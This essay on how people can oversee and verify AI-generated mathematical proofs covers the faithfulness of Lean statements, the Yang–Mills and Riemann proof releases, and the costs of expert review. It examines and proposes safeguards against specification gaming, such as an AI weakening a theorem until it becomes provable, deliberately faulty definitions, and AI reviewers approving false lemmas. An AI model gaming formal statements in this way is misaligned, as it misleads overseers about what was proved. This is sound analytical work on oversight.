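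A new claim in a new area has no such reference. At a minute a line, the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups would take about 93 hours to read, more than two working weeks. Most definitions take longer than a minute, and the reader must be a specialist. The work is substantial even for published theorems. Xena's *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time* describes a grant-funded team of postdoctoral researchers who wrote Lean statements for 50 recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

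Reading Lean may be easier to learn than this suggests. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who calls himself probably the worst student in his Lean course, reports that after about ten hours of classes he could confidently check that his own papers had the right formal statements. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, distinguishes ordinary autoformalization from "semi-autoformalization", in which a person guides the definitions and statements. His experience is encouraging, but nobody tested his judgment, and because he had written the papers, he already knew what each theorem was supposed to mean. An overseer who receives a theorem invented by a machine has to work that out before checking the formal statement.

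### How often formal statements are wrong

Published success rates often don't reflect whether the proved statement is the claimed one. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier projects that formalized whole textbooks for measuring success only by whether the kernel accepted the code. Their own project formalizes a differential equations textbook whose subject is largely missing from Mathlib, and adds a quality audit.

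In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote the replies on the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements. He could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0 percent. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry, where the claimed figure was about 60 percent, and found that the successes were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

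These are individual users' verdicts on parts of the collection, not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for all 26 books. They do show that the figure for the same book can be 56 percent or 0 percent, depending on whether the person counting looks at the meaning. Meta had tried to check for faithfulness but left most of that work to other AI models.

In Buzzard's count of OpenAI's October release, about 13 percent of the theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A reader can catch that kind of mismatch by comparing titles. The count does not cover code that states the main theorem wrongly. Models make the same sort of mistake in ordinary English, as Aletheia did with some of the Erdős problems.

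A small error rate among formal statements can become a large one among proved theorems, because a faulty statement is often easier to prove. Suppose a system formalizes 100 hard conjectures, and 5 of the formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy. If the system proves those 5 and 10 of the 95 faithful ones, a third of the 15 theorems the kernel accepts are misstated, although only 5 percent of the original statements were. The problem gets worse as the conjectures get harder. If the system proved only 2 of the faithful statements, 5 of the 7 accepted theorems would be misstated.

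### Safeguards

Reading every definition, down to the ones in Mathlib, is the basic safeguard, but readers skim, and the slip in `IsPerfect` is easy to miss. Proving test cases catches it. A reviewer who knows that 6 is perfect can ask for a Lean proof of `IsPerfect 6`, which is a routine calculation if the definition is correct. The faulty definition gives the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, so Lean can prove that 6 is not perfect. A reviewer can also ask for one object that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses, which exposes the empty theorem about perfect primes.

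Test cases cover only the cases somebody thinks of. The faulty condition that lets in 0 passes every test on positive numbers, and a dishonest author could write a definition that fails only at a single enormous number. A stronger check is to have someone who has not seen the machine's file write the definition or theorem from scratch, and then have Lean check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. For the invented file, the reviewer would ask for a proof that, for every n, `IsPerfect n` holds exactly when Mathlib's `Nat.Perfect n` does. No such proof exists for either faulty definition, so the reviewer does not need to choose test numbers. The comparator tool is stricter and requires the statements to match.

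This does not catch mistakes that both authors make. Two specialists may share a convention that the original claim did not use, or may both misread an ambiguous sentence in it. The restatement also has to come from a person who understands the claim, and Miranda thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot outsource.

*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates part of the review. It drafts all the formal statements with placeholders for the proofs, and a language model compares each draft with the source and either approves it or sends it back. The system locks the statements before it starts on the proofs. Locking is useful regardless of who does the reviewing, because a system that is stuck on a proof can no longer weaken the theorem until it becomes provable. The review itself is less reassuring, since Meta also relied on AI reviewers.

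Checking the written paper takes more work, because somebody has to compare each lemma with its formal version. One of Taylor's habits would help. He says a typical paper of more than a hundred pages on the equations he studies divides into five or six nearly independent parts, and he uses Lean to establish these as checkpoints before building on them. If OpenAI had required the Lean file to prove each numbered estimate as printed, the m + 5 in place of m + 4 would have shown up as a mismatch before anyone outside the company had to look for it.

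## Where the human step stalls

Human checkers can fail to reach a verdict because a proof is too long or too strange, or because its owners keep it private. Since September 2026, mathematicians have also faced famous results that Lean accepts before anyone can explain them.

### Too long: the Kepler conjecture

Hales and Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The text reduces a question about infinitely many spheres to a finite list of ways spheres can cluster around a central one. The programs then rule out every cluster on the list that might have allowed a denser packing than the one grocers use to stack oranges.

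The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who could work through the text but had no practical way to confirm all of the calculations. They stopped at 99 percent certainty, and the editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

The 99 percent figure was the impression of tired, conscientious readers rather than a calculation, and such impressions become less reliable as proofs get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each page independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that the reader missed. A 10-page proof would then have a 0.99 probability of containing no missed errors. That probability falls to 0.74 for 300 pages and to 0.32 for 1,147 pages, the length of a proof that OpenAI announced in October 2026.

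In January 2003 Hales began Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof, programs included, so that proof assistants could check it. The team used HOL Light and Isabelle, two systems older than Lean, and finished on 10 August 2014. The project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines, according to Hales, as reported by The Indian Express. One part of the computation, a check of about 23,000 inequalities, needed about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team also found and corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem still held.

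Flyspeck got past the point where the referees had stopped because its members only had to formalize one lemma at a time, while a referee had to become confident in the whole argument. The project took far more work than a journal could ask of volunteers, which is why for years hardly anyone took on a similar one.

Machines have removed most of that obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. A proof too long for people to read can therefore still be verified, provided the argument is correct and an AI system can formalize it.

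Long, flawed proofs have also become easier to deal with. On 20 November 2026 the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). An AI reader can be useful here even if it isn't trustworthy, because when it points to a particular line and explains what is wrong, a specialist can confirm or dismiss the complaint without reading the rest of the proof. The specialist would learn much less if the AI reported no problems.

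### Too strange: the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture, from 1985, concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers that share no common factor. The radical of abc, written rad(abc), is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. In 7 + 8 = 15 the primes are 7, 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 210, much larger than c. In 5 + 27 = 32 they are 5, 3 and 2, so the radical is only 30, and c is slightly larger. The conjecture is that such exceptions are rare in a precise sense: for every ε > 0, only finitely many of these sums have

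c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, claiming to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which relied on many of his earlier papers. Mathematicians held workshops on it in Oxford and Kyoto. A small group came to accept the proof, but most of the specialists who tried to read it gave up without finding either an error or an idea they could use.

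In March 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent about a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then wrote a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, in which they traced the problem to the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The corollary is an inequality between two quantities, and the abc conjecture is supposed to follow from it.

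Mochizuki's construction uses many separate copies of the same mathematical objects, including the real numbers, and the two quantities begin in different copies. Comparing them requires specifying how numbers in one copy correspond to numbers in another, much as comparing distances on two maps requires knowing their scales. Scholze and Stix argued that setting up all these correspondences consistently introduces extra factors of j², for a range of whole numbers j, and that these factors weaken the inequality so much that nothing useful follows from it. They thought the problem was too serious for small changes to fix.

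Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory until it became a different one. He said they had treated copies as identical when the argument needs them to stay distinct, so the difficulty was only in their version. They answered that keeping the copies distinct made no difference to the step in question. In 2021 Mochizuki's institute published the four papers in a journal it runs. He was the journal's chief editor but stayed out of the decision, and publication persuaded few mathematicians outside Kyoto. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona later proposed a repair, which neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepted.

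This case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to judge a strange argument by questioning whoever produced it. Mochizuki was available for years and wrote hundreds of pages of explanation, and Scholze is among the strongest mathematicians in the field. They met in person and still could not agree on whether one corollary had a proof, so an outsider could only count supporters on each side.

Formalization could restart it, because a proof assistant doesn't let a proof informally treat two copies as the same. Somebody would have to write each correspondence as an explicit function, and the kernel would reject any step that used a number from one copy as if it belonged to another. If Mochizuki is right, a formal proof of Corollary 3.12 would go through with the copies kept distinct, which would end the dispute. Mochizuki endorsed Lean for this purpose in 2025, when the formalization was still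 at the planning stage.

A failed attempt at formalization would settle less. Supporters could say that whoever wrote the code had misunderstood the theory, as they said of Scholze and Stix, and failing to find a formal proof doesn't show that none exists. An unrelated proof of the abc conjecture would establish the conjecture but leave open whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

An AI system that invents its own vocabulary could stall human readers in the same way, but people could also require it to write the formal version itself. Nobody could require that of Mochizuki in 2012, when it would have taken years of work.

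### Withheld: the Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody has shown that the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. Showing this is the "existence" half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, is showing that the theory predicts no massless particles.

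On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. According to the company's dates, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) by the Columbia mathematician and physics blogger Peter Woit, the model produced its written proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean formalization on 16 October. The company released neither. It gave the material to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists under David Gross, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before publishing it. A group of mathematicians OpenAI set up in September to advise it on releasing results called for immediate publication.

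The committee first checked whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which a kernel cannot do. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that this comparison was under way. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the code, about a million lines. They withheld the 1,147-page written proof and said they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

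On 25 November they released everything else they had. In a statement that day, Douglas and colleagues described the written material as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. They also disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on, which according to Mint includes techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

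An existence theorem for a theory such as Yang–Mills can be too weak because of how such theories are built. The usual method starts with a version of the theory on a grid of points and makes the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that the theories on some sequence of ever finer grids approach a limit, but it may establish very little about that limit. In a simpler example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays between −1 and 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that some of its terms, taken in order, approach a limit. Taking every other term gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where one starts, and the theorem does not determine which. A commenter on Woit's blog pointed out that taking the limit of a Yang–Mills theory on a grid might just be a complicated way to build a theory whose particles do not interact at all.

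The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of existence by compactness unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap or the standard axioms, by other means. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI proved existence in exactly the excluded way, so its claim to have solved half the problem is misleading. Jaffe is a member of the committee that accepted the proof. The committee's stronger tests are relevant to the exclusion's condition, but Woit had not changed his mind after the full release. Nobody in this argument disputes that the Lean code compiles, but they disagree about what its theorem amounts to.

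Checkers outside the committee needed only publication to start work, and they started at once. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. After the second release, he looked through the related material on larger theories. OpenAI had advertised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many of those particles their mass. He writes that the committee's assessments of these larger theories were highly incomplete.

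Gross and his colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, and compare it to the few days that moderators hold papers before posting them on the main preprint server. Their own experience supports this, since they found the weak theorem during the delay. But as another of Woit's commenters objected, the moderators do not post a paper's title and abstract while they hold the rest. OpenAI's announcement circulated for a month while outside critics could not test it. A rule that delayed the announcement along with the proof would still allow a private check, without publicizing a claim that critics could not yet test. The committee says a professional society should host the discussion about such rules, and the committee will not delay further releases in the meantime.

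### Accepted by Lean, explained by nobody

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, unlike the Yang–Mills one, had been public from the first day. GPT-6 Astra produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours, according to The Next Web, but specialists were taking weeks to work through the 166-page paper.

Some of the difficulty came from the model's writing. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. A human author usually gives that information in an introduction and in remarks between lemmas, but a kernel can check a proof without it. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, called it "a terribly written paper".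 He was also unhappy with his and Alpöge's own rushed and heavily AI-assisted write-up, but said its introduction at least contained the key ideas.

The specialists still thought the theorem was true, mainly because the Lean code compiled. Bastounis and colleagues later found mismatches between the code and the paper, which added to readers' difficulties.

At first, the Riemann proof came with even less explanation for people to read, only a four-page note that Alpöge posted with the 17 million lines. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me". Claude supplied, among other things, the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Terence Tao remarked that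 there was at least a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. By his own account, Alpöge could answer only some of the questions.

Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were. Torres summarizes the order: a readable proof about the Euler equations, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes, and then the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean and seemed to draw on much of modern number theory.

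People began working through the Riemann proof almost immediately. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with three AI systems. As Rubinstein (2026) describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the classical language of the subject, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see the outline of the argument, but the hardest part is still only in Lean.

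On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition for readers has about 300,000. By the next day six kernels had accepted the compact edition. Most of what had made Alpöge's proof impossible to read was padding, as he had suspected. Even the edition for readers is shorter than Flyspeck, whose 500,000 lines took people eleven years to write.

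By early December some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, one of them, was still saying that nobody fully understood it. A shorter formal proof and an explanation that follows it would restart human reading in such cases. One way to get them would be to reward models for producing them, as well as for writing code that compiles. Someone still needs to check Rubinstein's guide against the Lean code, as with any explanation written from such code.

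### Whether this is a stall at all

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof convinced only the people who had followed it. Hindustan Times described the Lean check of the Riemann Hypothesis proof as being as close to confirmation as anyone could offer for now. Within days, and without having followed the argument, Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof. The twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture proof took four years to reach the same figure and stopped there. Anyone who wants more certainty about the Riemann proof can run another checker.

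People who think the purpose of mathematics is understanding generally don't dispute the certainty, and the *Leiden Declaration* values both understanding and certainty. On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, said the problem had been about "the human understanding behind it" as well as the answer. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the object of mathematics is the question "why?", which the Riemann proof does not answer.

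Tao developed the argument in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people find their way around a subject but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution, so an AI system that solves a problem early may remove the reason for exploring the mathematics around it. He said more blind optimization of problem-solving alone was "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". In a talk at Harvard, he proposed that people concentrate on asking new questions, explaining theorems intuitively and directing the tools, according to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*.

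Mathematicians also disagree about when to publish. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

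An overseer has different purposes from a mathematician, and the answer depends on which of them is at stake.

Certainty is enough for deciding whether to rely on one exact claim, such as that a number is prime. Gary Miller published a primality test in 1976 that starts by writing an odd number n as 2ˢd + 1, with d odd. The number passes for a base a if aᵈ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, or if one of aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on, up to the power 2ˢ⁻¹d, leaves remainder n − 1. Every prime passes for every base that it doesn't divide. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that if the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true, every composite n fails for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². Testing the bases up to 161 would then be enough to show that 8053 is prime, which no single pair of numbers could certify. For a number of six hundred digits the limit is about 3.8 million, which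 is manageable, whereas trying every possible factor is infeasible.

A programmer who uses this test needs the hypothesis to be true but doesn't use anything from its proof. A Lean proof has been available since 20 November, and an explanation would not make the test more accurate. Other tests can now prove large numbers prime without the hypothesis, but the same reasoning applies to any program or theorem that uses a certified result exactly as stated.

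How much certainty helps an overseer also depends on how much doubt there was before. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, so a proof could mostly add an explanation. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit computer scientists had long assumed on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of problem. A correct disproof would matter immediately to people who had relied on that limit, even if they couldn't follow the argument.

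It is harder to predict when related claims will fail with only a certificate. The five Riemann theorems cover the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function made by adding multiples of two Dirichlet L-functions. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but infinitely many of its zeros lie off the line where the Riemann Hypothesis places the zeta function's nontrivial zeros. Someone with only the certificates and a list of similar functions might well guess wrongly about this one. A reader who understood the subject would notice that, unlike the zeta function, it is not a product over the primes, and would expect any proof of the hypothesis to use such a product.

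The same problem has more practical consequences in fluid dynamics. Buckmaster told NPR that insight into the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to tools for understanding complicated flows, and then to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. The theorem establishes that some smooth flow breaks down, but an engineer wants to know whether a slightly different flow also does, which depends on the mechanism of the breakdown.

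Formal proofs can partly substitute for understanding because every step is explicit. Software can list which facts about the zeta function a proof uses, and Rubinstein's second version lists the published results that the Lean development relies on. An overseer could remove one assumption and see which steps stop compiling. But a failed step shows only that this proof needs the assumption, and the related claim may still be true for another reason.

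Certainty that a proof is correct helps least with noticing problems that nobody asked about. Lean accepted OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem, but that could not have shown the committee that the theorem was too weak. The committee members noticed because they knew what properties a Yang–Mills theory must have, and Woit noticed the missing Higgs field for the same reason. In both cases, they recognized the problem without fully understanding the proof.

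So an overseer most needs to know the subject, and a person can know it without having followed the particular argument. This weakens the claim that reliance must wait until someone understands the proof. But it strengthens Tao's concern about the long run, because people have usually learned a subject by trying to prove things. *Defector* makes a similar point about conjectures, since mathematicians have come up with new ones using the intuition they gained while struggling with older ones.

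The Yang–Mills committee shows how few experts there can be. Woit remarked that its only expert in the rigorous construction of such theories was Arthur Jaffe, who is 88. Witten told Mint that if there had been ten mathematicians like Balaban, people would have finished the construction by the 1990s.

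## What each accepted result costs

Few people could have judged the Yang–Mills proof at any price, and even for ordinary claims expert time is the scarcest input. Counting wages and machine costs along with labour, and dividing by the yield to cover the failures, gives

cost per accepted result = (g + s + q·h·w) / y.

Here g is the cost of generating a proposal and s is the cost of screening it by machine. Experts then read a share q of the proposals and spend h hours on each, at w dollars an hour. The yield, y, is measured over all proposals, including those that no expert reads.

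### Expert hours per result

Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems supplies real values for q and y. Its agent attempted 700 problems, mathematicians graded 200 of the answers, and 13 of those solved the problem Erdős meant. If each answer took three hours to grade, which is an assumption, the expert time per result was

q·h / y = (200/700 × 3) / (13/700) = 600/13 ≈ 46 hours.

The 13 solutions took an average of about 46 hours each, or about $4,600 at an assumed $100 an hour. Only four seemed to be new, so the average per new solution was 150 hours, or $15,000.

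The estimate depends heavily on the assumed three hours per answer. At one hour per answer, each result takes 15 hours, and at ten, 154. The team probably used specialists more sparingly, because non-specialists first cut 212 answers to 27. If non-specialists spent an hour on each of the 212 and specialists spent ten hours on each of the 27, the total would be 482 hours, or 37 per result, 21 of them from specialists.

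Machines can still cost more than experts. OpenAI's figure of under $2,000 for each of its ten August solutions leaves out the failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeded, g/y alone could reach $20,000 per solution.

Measured reviewing times would be better than assumed ones, but published accounts of refereeing tend to give calendar time, which doesn't convert into hours of work because referees have other jobs. Anthropic says that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. Several mathematicians had been checking an earlier version for two months when one of them found a critical gap, which took a year to repair. Kevin Buzzard told Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language models is typically "an extremely costly human-led process", but he gave no figure.

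### When a backlog grows

Suppose AI systems produce N claims a month, each claim takes h expert hours to check, and experts have H hours a month for checking. If N·h is greater than H, the backlog of unchecked claims grows by N − H/h a month.

Checking all 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 person-years of 1,800 hours, assuming 40 hours per manuscript. If one reading could cover a whole family of related results, the 372 families would take about eight person-years. Ten specialists who each spared 20 hours a month could check five manuscripts a month and would need twelve years for all 722. If OpenAI published 50 more every month, the queue would grow by 45 a month.

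Even these figures are optimistic, because specialists are not interchangeable. A number theorist with a free week cannot check a proof in fluid dynamics, so one field can have a long queue while experts in another have time to spare.

A backlog like this already exists in Banach space theory, the study of a broad class of mostly infinite-dimensional spaces in which every vector has a length. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes an automated search through 1,433 papers for open questions, which language models then tried to answer. By July, people had reviewed 41 of the resulting packets, verifying 31 and rejecting 10. They had not yet reviewed another 709, including 126 that claimed full solutions and 102 that claimed counterexamples. Checking only those 228 would take 684 hours at three hours per packet, or about five person-years at 40 hours per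 packet.

The 76 percent pass rate probably overstates the system's reliability, since the two mathematicians chose which outputs to check. They name verification, not proof generation, as one of the project's main bottlenecks. The supply of questions is not a constraint, since a program flagged 42,483 passages that looked like open problems when they extended the search to functional analysis papers from 2000 onwards.

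In the model, raising the yield y from 0.5 to 0.99 roughly halves the reading time per accepted result, but it can never fall below the time needed to read one proof. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. At 40 hours a paper, reading them would take 500 people working eight hours a day. Kontorovich would prefer ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he had learned to read the formal statements.

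The Erdős figures show how much human time a kernel could save. Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. If an AI system had tried to formalize all 200 and succeeded with exactly the correct ones, people would have had only 63 formal statements to read. At an assumed hour each, that is 63 hours, or about five hours per result instead of 46. Fifty of the 63 hours would be spent on answers that correctly prove something other than the intended problem.

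People could avoid that waste by vetting a formal statement of every problem before the run. For 700 problems this would take 700 hours, or 54 hours per result, which is more than the original grading took. But they would have to do it only once, because every later system could work on the same statements.

### Formalization by hand

The saving disappears if people have to write the formal proofs at Floris van Doorn's estimated rate of days or weeks per textbook page.

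The best-known example involving a research theorem is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He was not certain of the argument, and according to Spektrum nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin confirmed the part that most worried Scholze within six months and finished checking the whole theorem in July 2022, nineteen months after the request.

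Writing a formal proof takes a lot of effort because it must include everything a reader would supply without noticing. The usual measure of this expansion is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal text divided by the length of the informal one. Freek Wiedijk found it to be around four in examples from the early 2000s, but it can be much larger. A standard textbook proof that √2 is irrational takes about a dozen lines of print, while the version Kontorovich made with AI tools in 2025 has 140 lines of Lean. The extra lines explain, for example, why a fraction can be put in lowest terms and why a whole number that isn't even must be one more than an even number.

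Mathlib already contains the theorem about √2, so anyone can cite it in one line. The work needed to formalize a result therefore depends on what the library already has. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. He thought the literature was growing faster than the formal libraries. If so, the libraries would never catch up unless machines did the formalizing.

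### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The change is easiest to see with Fermat's Last Theorem, because people and machines have both worked on formalizing its proof. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) described a five-year project, then just over eight months old, to formalize a modern proof in Lean. The British research council EPSRC gave Buzzard £1 million for it. Anthropic started its own attempt on 7 August 2026, and Claude finished it on 17 August.

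According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the people on Anthropic's team wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, such as that one object "sounds high priority". Dozens of Claude agents wrote the other 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University. The run succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic had built with colleagues at Columbia. Prove2Me stores each theorem statement as a node in a shared graph, with links to the statements its proof uses. If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can prove A on the assumption that B and C are true while others work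 on B and C. The theorem at the top is proved once every branch has a proof.

A false statement anywhere in the graph wastes the work that depends on it, so agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks could miss errors. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma as a reviewer. Another agent had then found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had argued for without computing. Mistakes like this used up computing time but could not make the final theorem wrong, since the kernel would never accept a proof of the false lemma.

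Anthropic used the comparator tool to confirm that the final theorem matches Mathlib's statement, so nobody has to read the 29,511 intermediate theorems. The human effort needed to check such a theorem does not grow with the length of its proof.

The comparison with Buzzard's project needs some qualification. Claude followed an older exposition of Wiles's argument, not the modern one that Buzzard is formalizing. It also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one, and built on Mathlib, so the result relied on years of human work done before the eleven days began. Buzzard's grant also commits him to contributing the foundations to Mathlib, which Anthropic has not done.

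Buzzard had put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9 percent, so for him the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. The speed impressed him, as he explains in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He expects that if a group of AI agents can formalize thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, people will start formalizing new research as they produce it.

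### What the computing cost

Anthropic reports that the Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. It ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so no customer received a bill. As an illustration, The Next Web applied Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens and got $300,000. That is about $10 for each theorem in the final proof.

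The true figure could be lower, because a company runs its own models for less than it charges others. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read, which customers usually pay for too. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 tokens a line, far more than a line of code contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages between agents and abandoned attempts. Better models could reduce this part of the cost by making fewer mistakes, even if the price per token stayed the same.

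Individuals can already do smaller projects. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes). The agents finished in three days.

### The Stacks Project

In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated all of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company imposed a loose hierarchy on the agents and let them find their own tasks. One of its Lean experts taught them what good formal mathematics looks like, and the company says they later picked up this taste on their own. The article doesn't give the compute cost or the number of hours people worked.

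At one week per page, near the middle of van Doorn's estimate, a person would have needed about 170 years. The ratio, about 2,100 lines of Lean per page, is also far higher than in the √2 example, even though much of the Stacks Project is denser than a textbook.

Every definition and theorem in the Stacks translation has to be faithful to the original, because Axiom wants mathematicians and AI agents to build on its library. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only the final statement has to mean what people think it means. At an assumed hour per page, comparing the Stacks translation with the original would take 7,654 hours, a little over four person-years. The complaints about Meta's formalized textbooks show why this comparison can't be skipped.

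If the translation is faithful, it greatly benefits people who want to check new work in algebraic geometry. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that they had previously had little to build on. They could now cite a definition instead of writing it, as Kontorovich could have cited Mathlib for √2. The four person-years of work would then be spread across all the later results that use the library.

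### What people do after the kernel accepts

Even when a proof compiles, people have to vet its definitions and decide whether the question was worth asking. Acuaviva and Acuaviva chose five harder problems themselves or took them from colleagues, because they wanted results that specialists would care about. They expect that telling significant theorems from correct but uninteresting ones will become a defining skill of mathematical research.

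Tidying the code is the most visible work. Anthropic acknowledges that the Fermat proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Mathlib's reviewers do not accept AI reviews and are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code, most of which is poor, according to The Next Web. About 3,000 proposed changes were open in September, with over 600 in the active review queue. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading the 10.5 million lines, excluding boilerplate, would take one reviewer 29 years of full-time work.

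However, machines can do much of the tidying before a person reads the proof. At the same assumed speed, one person could read the 76,000 lines of the compact Riemann proof in under ten weeks.

Explaining a proof also takes people's time, even when a model drafts the explanation. For four of their five problems, Acuaviva and Acuaviva found the models' arguments essentially correct, and most of their work went into the writing and organization. They also had to fix a few misattributed theorems and fill in steps that the model had called immediate. The fifth proof, about fifty pages long in their paper, needed much more work. The model had the right structure but had only indicated some parts and used some terms before defining them.

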